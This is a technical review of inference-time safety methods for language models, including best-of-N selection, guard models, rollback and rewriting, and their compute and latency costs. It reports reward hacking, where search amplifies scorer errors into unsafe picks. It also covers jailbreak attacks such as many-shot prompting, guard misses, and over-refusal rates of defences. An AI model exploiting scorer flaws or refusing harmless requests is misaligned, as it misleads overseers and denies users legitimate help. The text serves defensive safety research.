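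On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, selection by the reward model alone peaked at 79.3% accuracy and fell to 71.5% with 512 draws. With the penalty, accuracy at 512 draws was 81.1%. On BigBench-Hard, a more varied set of reasoning tasks, the reward model's accuracy fell from a peak of 17.3% to 1.7%. The penalty raised the final accuracy to 11.0%, but picking the most familiar answer without using the reward model gave 22.1%. Part of the gain from the penalty may come from formatting. In one example from Yu and colleagues, the answer that the reward model scored highest was wrong and lacked the required answer line. They think the missing line is probably why the answer looked unfamiliar.

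They expect the results to carry over to safety but didn't test this. It is hard to decide what should count as typical. A network trained on the model's answers to jailbreak prompts would learn mostly from compliant answers, so the penalty could count against a refusal. Training it on answers known to be safe would avoid that, but a harmful answer in a calm, familiar style might still get only a small penalty. The method seems better suited to strange text that exploits a scorer than to ordinary prose that a guard model misclassifies.

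### Robot control

Contamination and amplification can also occur outside text. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied a model that controls a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. At each decision, the model proposed N short sequences of movements. A physics simulator predicted the result of each sequence and scored it for task progress and for safety violations, such as touching a person's hand. The researchers deliberately added errors to these predictions, then checked the outcomes of the chosen movements in an accurate simulator.

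The researchers applied a hard filter to saved decisions, with errors of about 10 centimetres in the predicted positions of objects. They kept only the movements predicted to be safe and chose the one with the most progress. The number of unsafe movements that got through rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75. Some of this increase may come from fewer abstentions, which the count leaves out. The filter rejected every candidate at 268 decisions when there were 5 candidates, but at none when there were 75. In tests with errors in how strongly the simulated arm responded, the researchers used a weighted sum of the safety and progress scores instead of a filter, so there were no abstentions. Unsafe movements that the simulator had predicted to be safe still increased with N, from 17 to 50 when the simulated arm responded too weakly and from 16 to 42 when it responded too strongly.

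Even so, more candidates helped slightly on average. Across all 60 test cases and all three kinds of error, the share of attempts with a safety violation fell from 10.3% with one candidate to 9.1% with 75. With an accurate simulator it fell to 4.5%, so the errors removed most of the benefit but did not reverse it. Violations rose in some groups of tasks, but Khattar and colleagues picked those groups after seeing the results. In one group, violations rose from 10% with 30 candidates to 18% with 75.

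Soft best-of-N reduced violations under all three kinds of error, for example from 7.8% to 5.2% when the simulated arm responded too weakly. The best value of a differed between the three, so a developer would need to know which kind of error to expect. Recalibrating the weights on safety and progress reduced violations for only one kind of error and increased them for the other two. For errors in object positions, the fitted weight on safety was zero, presumably because the predicted violations had become too noisy to be useful. All three kinds of error came from a modified simulator, and a learned scorer may go wrong in different ways.

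### Beam and tree search

Wachi and colleagues' theory applies only to independent draws of complete answers, not to beam search or Monte Carlo tree search. The researchers suggest that these searches may amplify a filter's errors more strongly by repeatedly steering the text towards high scores, but they have not measured this.

Saffron's token-level search might select unsafe answers because, unlike best-of-N, it can build answers that ordinary sampling would almost never produce. If the guard scores some unsafe answers as safe and the search can reach them one token at a time, a fairly narrow beam might be enough to find one. But the search can also drop a bad answer early, so it could make unsafe answers more or less likely overall. To measure the effect, researchers could run Saffron at increasing widths and have an independent judge read the full answers, counting separately the unsafe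 ones that Llama Guard scored as safe.

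## The cost of deployment

A provider that runs a search on all its traffic spends most of the extra computation on harmless questions. The alternative that takes the least computation is to generate one answer, check it with a guard model and return a stock refusal if the answer fails the check. Search is worth deploying only if it improves on that refusal often enough to justify the extra computation and delay.

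### A cost model

At two operations per parameter per token, an 8-billion-parameter policy model needs 8 TFLOP to generate a 500-token answer, and a 1-billion-parameter scorer that processes it once adds 1 TFLOP. The table applies the same rule to search.

| Design | Generation (TFLOP) | Scoring (TFLOP) | Total (TFLOP) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One answer, no check | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| One answer, 1B guard | 8 | 1 | 9 |
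| Best-of-16, 1B scorer | 128 | 16 | 144 |
| Best-of-16, 8B scorer | 128 | 128 | 256 |
| Beam of 16, 8 candidates per token, 1B PRM | 128 | 128 | 256 |
| Same beam, scorer that rates all tokens in one call | 128 | 16 | 144 |

These estimates assume that every answer is 500 tokens long and that each model stores its earlier results, so it never processes the same token twice. They leave out the prompt and the attention work that grows with the length of the text. The candidate tokens in a beam require no extra computation from the policy model, because one pass gives all their probabilities.

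Compute depends as much on the size of the scorer as on how often the search calls it. Best-of-16 with an 8B scorer makes 16 calls and the beam with a PRM makes 64,000, yet both use 256 TFLOP. STAIR's graphs leave out its 8B scorer and therefore omit about half of the compute.

As with Saffron, most of the possible saving comes from storing earlier results. A PRM that re-read the whole text for every candidate would raise the beam search total to about 32,000 TFLOP. FaRMA, Rashid and colleagues' one-call scorer, was more than six times faster than scoring candidates one at a time, whereas the figures in the table imply a saving of less than half. The older methods may have repeated work that those figures exclude, and each separate call also takes time.

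Search adds proportionally less compute when the prompt is long, because the prompt can be processed once and the stored results reused for every answer. Processing a 2,000-token prompt takes 32 TFLOP for the policy model and 4 TFLOP for a 1B guard. If all 16 answers share the stored results, best-of-16 takes 180 TFLOP, which is four times the 45 TFLOP needed for one checked answer, rather than sixteen times.

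### Delay, memory and streaming

If a server generates 50 tokens per second for each answer, a 500-token answer takes 10 seconds. Without any check, the user can start reading almost immediately. Best-of-16 can generate its answers in parallel and may finish in little more than 10 seconds, but the user sees nothing until the slowest answer is complete and scoring is done. A guard that checks only the finished answer causes nearly the same wait.

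Beam search also has to wait for the scorer before each new step. If scoring takes 5 milliseconds, a search over single tokens adds 2.5 seconds to a 500-token answer, while a search over long reasoning steps waits only a few times. During a beam search, the system can safely show only text that all surviving branches share. ARMOR keeps a single branch, so it could show each step once the PRM has chosen it, but the user would still wait for the whole answer because the early steps are hidden reasoning and ARMOR chooses among several versions of the final answer.

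Memory is a smaller problem for a single user. An 8B model takes up about 16 GB at two bytes per parameter, and an 8B scorer needs another 16 GB. Llama 3.1 8B stores about 0.13 MB of intermediate results per token, so sixteen 500-token answers need roughly 1 GB. On a busy server, the 15 extra answers use memory and processing time that could have served 15 other users. Generating the answers in parallel shortens the wait for one user, but the provider still pays to generate all 16.

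### What production classifiers cost

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes classifiers that Anthropic developed to protect its Claude models from jailbreaks. The classifiers added an estimated 23.7% to the cost of running the model, the lowest overhead among the methods compared. The estimate is based on per-token costs for a random sample of Claude.ai queries and assumes efficient implementations such as prompt caching. Training the classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku instead of the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet also kept the overhead down. In the cost model above, a 1B guard adds 12.5% to an 8B model's compute, and best-of-16 with the same guard adds 1,700%.

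The classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals, on 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai's free and paying users.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a later system that uses much less compute for the routine check. The paper compares four designs. The oldest has separate classifiers for the prompt and the answer, the second has one classifier that reads both together, and the third splits the work into two stages. The production version also has two stages, starting with a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of numbers the policy model has already computed, and then using a heavier ensemble of classifiers. If the model computes 4,096 of these numbers per token, the probe takes about 8,000 operations per token, compared with the 16 billion an 8B model needs to generate the token.

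The production version was the most robust of the four and used the least compute. The developers measured robustness as the number of serious vulnerabilities that human attackers found per thousand queries. This adjusts for differences in the number of queries each system received, but not in the attackers' skill. The refusal rates come from the first week after each system went live.

Both papers describe systems that block answers instead of choosing among several. It is hard to find a clear public statement that a deployed product uses safety-scored search. This is weak evidence that no product does, because users can't tell whether a provider generates several answers and discards all but one.

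### What search adds to a refusal

On a plainly harmful request, search adds little, because the safe answer it finds is usually a refusal, which a guard can supply without further generation. Search can also make the result less safe. In the earlier contamination example, drawing up to 16 answers and stopping at the first that passes raises the rate of unsafe answers from 9% to 47%.

Search is more useful when a safe and helpful answer exists but the first sample isn't one. If the guard rejects an answer that recommends bleach for cleaning a kettle, a system without search refuses a harmless question, while a search could return an answer that recommends descaler. Search can also help when the guard wrongly rejects a good answer because of an alarming word.

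To measure this benefit, researchers could run the search on prompts that a guard-and-refuse system refuses, then report how often the search returns a safe and useful answer and how often it returns an unsafe one. The test should include harmless prompts and a judge that wasn't used for selection. The papers on STAIR, ARMOR, Saffron and InferenceGuard don't make this comparison.

The refusal figure in *Constitutional Classifiers* puts a rough upper limit on how much search could help ordinary traffic. If all the extra refusals were mistakes and best-of-16 could replace every one with a good answer, it would help in about one conversation in 260. Running it on one prompt from every conversation would take 135 TFLOP more per prompt than a guard check, or about 35,500 TFLOP per corrected refusal, which is enough to write 4,400 ordinary answers. Running it only after a refusal would take 144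 TFLOP per correction, enough to write 18.

The calculation mixes Claude's refusal rate with the cost of a much smaller model, so only its order of magnitude is meaningful. It also leaves out unsafe answers that a guard misses but a better scorer would have ranked below a safe one. Still, the difference is large enough that searching on every prompt is hard to justify for a general assistant.

### Searching only after a failed check

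The simplest design that uses less compute is rewind-and-repeat, in which a guard checks each answer and the model draws another if it fails. If each answer independently fails with probability q, this takes 1/(1 − q) draws on average. The table shows the compute required at 9 TFLOP per checked answer, with and without a limit of 16 draws.

| q | Average draws, no limit | TFLOP | Average draws, limit of 16 | TFLOP | Refused after 16 |
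| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.02 | 1.02 | 9.2 | 1.02 | 9.2 | under 0.1% |
| 0.50 | 2.0 | 18 | 2.0 | 18 | under 0.1% |
| 0.90 | 10 | 90 | 8.1 | 73 | 19% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 900 | 14.9 | 134 | 85% |

If 99% of prompts have a q of 0.02 and the other 1% are attacks with a q of 0.90, the average compute per prompt with the limit is about 9.8 TFLOP, 9% more than one guard check uses.

The drawback is the wait on difficult prompts, since writing 16 answers one after another would take 160 seconds at the speed assumed above. A system could instead write the other 15 in parallel once the first one fails, and finish in about 20 seconds. This uses more compute on the rare difficult prompts, but ordinary users wouldn't notice.

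The check can also start with a stage that needs little compute. *TrajGuard* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tracks the policy model's internal states while it writes and scores how much more they resemble its states on harmful instructions than on harmless ones. If the smoothed score stays above a threshold for three tokens in a row, the system pauses while the policy model judges the text so far, and ends the answer if the verdict is unsafe.

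For answers of up to 128 tokens from Vicuna-7B, an older open-weight model, the monitor alone added 0.8 milliseconds per answer but raised the false-positive rate on harmless prompts by 18.4 percentage points. Calling the judge every 40 tokens added 750 milliseconds and raised the rate by only 1 point. Using the monitor and judge together added 190 milliseconds and also raised the rate by 1 point. In this combined setup, the judge ran an average of 0.06 times per prompt on ordinary instructions and 0.47 times on harmless XSTest prompts.

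TrajGuard only stops unsafe answers, but its alarm could also trigger a search for better ones. If every judge call on ordinary instructions triggered best-of-16, the average compute would be about 17 TFLOP per prompt. Searching only after the judge confirms the danger would reduce that further. The monitor needs the model's internal states, which a provider has for its own model but not for one it reaches through another company's API.

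### Rewriting part of an answer

*CARE* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) holds back the most recent 40 tokens from the user, and a guard model reads the whole text after every 20 new tokens. If the guard finds the text unsafe, the system deletes only the hidden tokens, returns the policy model to its earlier state and rewrites that stretch, up to five times. The user sees a continuous stream that lags about 40 tokens behind, or 0.8 seconds at 50 tokens per second.

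A 1B guard that checks a 500-token answer 25 times uses about 1 TFLOP if it stores its earlier results. If it rereads the answer from the start at each check, it reads 6,500 tokens in total and uses 13 TFLOP, more than the policy model used to write the answer.

Hu and colleagues tested the method with Qwen2.5-7B on BeaverTails prompts. Quality in the table is the share of answers that GPT-4o rated above its own.

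| Method | Harmful answers | Quality | Average wait in tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No intervention | 12.3% | | |
| Rollback and plain resampling | 10.1% | 58.3 | 66 |
| Rollback with a fixed apologetic opening | 6.1% | 55.2 | 54 |
| Rollback and self-criticism | 4.5% | 56.0 | 57 |

Plain resampling removed less than a fifth of the harmful answers, even with five retries. The model continued from the same earlier text, so it probably wrote something similar. In the self-criticism method, the model criticises its own answer, starting with an apology, then continues the answer with that criticism included. This worked much better than resampling, which fits Ghosal and colleagues' finding that a short safety reminder helped more than drawing extra candidates.

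An answer that breaks off with "I'm sorry, I just realized" and explains why the request is harmful is close to a refusal, so a comparison with actual refusals is also important. Hu and colleagues don't report results for a system that stops at the first alarm and returns a stock refusal, so their figures don't show how much useful help the rewriting preserves.

A longer hidden buffer helped more than extra retries. Adding retries stopped reducing the share of harmful answers at around 4.5%. Lengthening the buffer to 60 tokens with one retry cut the share to about 1%, but raised the average wait to about 120 tokens, which works out to about one rollback per answer under the paper's definition of waiting. Only 12% of the original answers were harmful, so the guard was probably interrupting many harmless ones too.

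Another version makes one rollback and then keeps the intervention on for the rest of the answer, without further checks. With full-strength contrastive decoding, which steers the model away from the word choices of an uncensored model, this version reduced harmful answers from 4.6% to 3.5%, but quality fell from 49.6 to 45.4. Fewer guard calls therefore don't necessarily make answers less safe, but a strong intervention can make the rest of the answer worse.

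Measuring the wait in tokens leaves out the guard's own running time. Rollback also can't take back text the user has already seen. If the danger becomes clear only after 100 tokens, the first 60 are already on the screen.

### Three candidates with safer openings

Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) designed ALIGNBEAM for models that lost much of their safety training when they were specialised for fields such as medicine or finance. For the first few tokens, usually six, it averages the specialist model's next-token probabilities with those of a small, safer model. It starts a candidate opening from each of the three most likely first tokens. The specialist model then completes all three openings without the small model, and a 3-billion-parameter judge model picks the safest response.

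In the published algorithm, the specialist finishes all three short openings. For 500-token answers from an 8B specialist, the cost model gives about 33 TFLOP, four times the compute for one answer. A diagram in the paper shows a different version, in which the judge chooses among the openings and the specialist finishes only one. That would take about 8.4 TFLOP, but six tokens give the judge little information.

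The measured delay is consistent with the published algorithm. On Llama-3.1-8B, a base model without safety training, the average time per answer rose from 3.3 to 16.9 seconds. Finishing and judging the candidates took 11.7 of the 16.9 seconds (about 69%), slightly longer than the model alone would need to write three answers one after another. Generating the candidates in parallel could remove much of that time. Blending the probabilities took about 5 seconds for only 15 tokens, longer than the model alone needed for a whole answer, so this step could probably be made faster too.

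Chawla and colleagues also compared ALIGNBEAM with a Llama Guard filter on the same model. The table shows the percentage of prompts refused.

| Method | Harmful, HarmBench | Harmful, AdvBench | Harmless, OR-Bench-Hard | Harmless, JBB-Benign |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No defence | 15.0 | 17.5 | 11.0 | 10.0 |
| Fixed opening for the reply | 82.0 | 97.7 | 23.7 | 29.0 |
| Llama Guard on the answer | 98.2 | 99.4 | 34.6 | 39.0 |
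| ALIGNBEAM | 79.6 | 94.4 | 22.3 | 26.0 |

The ALIGNBEAM paper comes closest to comparing selection against the use of a guard and a refusal. ALIGNBEAM refused fewer harmless prompts than Llama Guard, but also fewer harmful ones, so the paper's claim that it "matches" Llama Guard on safety is too generous. Forcing a fixed opening on a single answer gave almost the same results as ALIGNBEAM and slowed generation by a factor of 2.4 to 3.2, instead of about five.

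The counts come from a list of stock phrases, so they don't show whether the other answers were useful or even safe. A separate judge that read the content rated 91.6% of ALIGNBEAM's HarmBench answers as not harmful.

The choice among three candidates contributed little to these refusals. Without the judge, ALIGNBEAM refused slightly more harmful prompts on both benchmarks (81.4% and 97.9%). The researchers conclude that the judge mainly reduces unnecessary refusals, because refusals on XSTest rose from 40.0% to 46.4% without it. But they used all 450 XSTest prompts, about 200 of which are harmful, so some of the additional refusals may have been correct.

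### Delays measured on Llama-3.1-8B

In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) timed several defences on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct against many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with examples of an assistant answering harmful requests. With 64 examples in the prompt, the defences added these delays.

| Defence | Added time |
| --- | --- |
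| Append one example of a refusal | 0.05 s |
| Insert ten safety examples | 0.3 s |
| Check how predictable the prompt is | 0.9 s |
| Generate five answers and rank them | 7.5 s |

Generating and ranking was by far the slowest, at 7.5 seconds, but it is unclear what the researchers timed. They call this defence Goal Prioritization, but Liu and colleagues classed a defence with the same name as guidance in the prompt and measured a delay of less than 0.1 milliseconds per token. The 7.5 seconds is plausible for five answers written one after another, but it is weak evidence about the speed of best-of-N.

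Guard timings also depend heavily on the set-up. Liu and colleagues report that Llama Guard 3 added 38.5 milliseconds per token on Vicuna-7B, but they applied it once, to the prompt, so the per-token figure depends on the length of the answer. Chawla and colleagues report that Llama Guard filters made generation about four to six times slower, but they ran the filters with three candidates to match ALIGNBEAM, and a plain guard check needs only one answer.

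In tests with 32 examples and related multi-turn attacks, the slowest defence was far from the safest. Llama Guard 3 classified about 77% of attacks as successful without a defence, 64% with Goal Prioritization and 2% with the appended refusal. The appended refusal raised the refusal rate on XSTest only from 9.0% to 9.2%. If independent tests confirm these results, best-of-N would be a poor use of compute against this kind of attack.

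Chen and colleagues also timed two methods that retrain the model, which took 4.2 and 5.5 hours. If the shorter run, for a method called MUSE, used one GPU that sustained 200 TFLOP per second, it would have used about 3 million TFLOP. That equals the extra compute best-of-16 uses over a guard check on 22,000 prompts. MUSE reduced successful attacks to about 30% but raised refusals on XSTest to 28%.

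*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* argues for methods that leave the model unchanged, because a developer may otherwise have to retrain for each application, group of users or change in safety requirements. The argument is strongest for models with little traffic. If a specialised model receives 300 prompts a day, best-of-16 would take about 75 days to use as much extra compute as that one training run.
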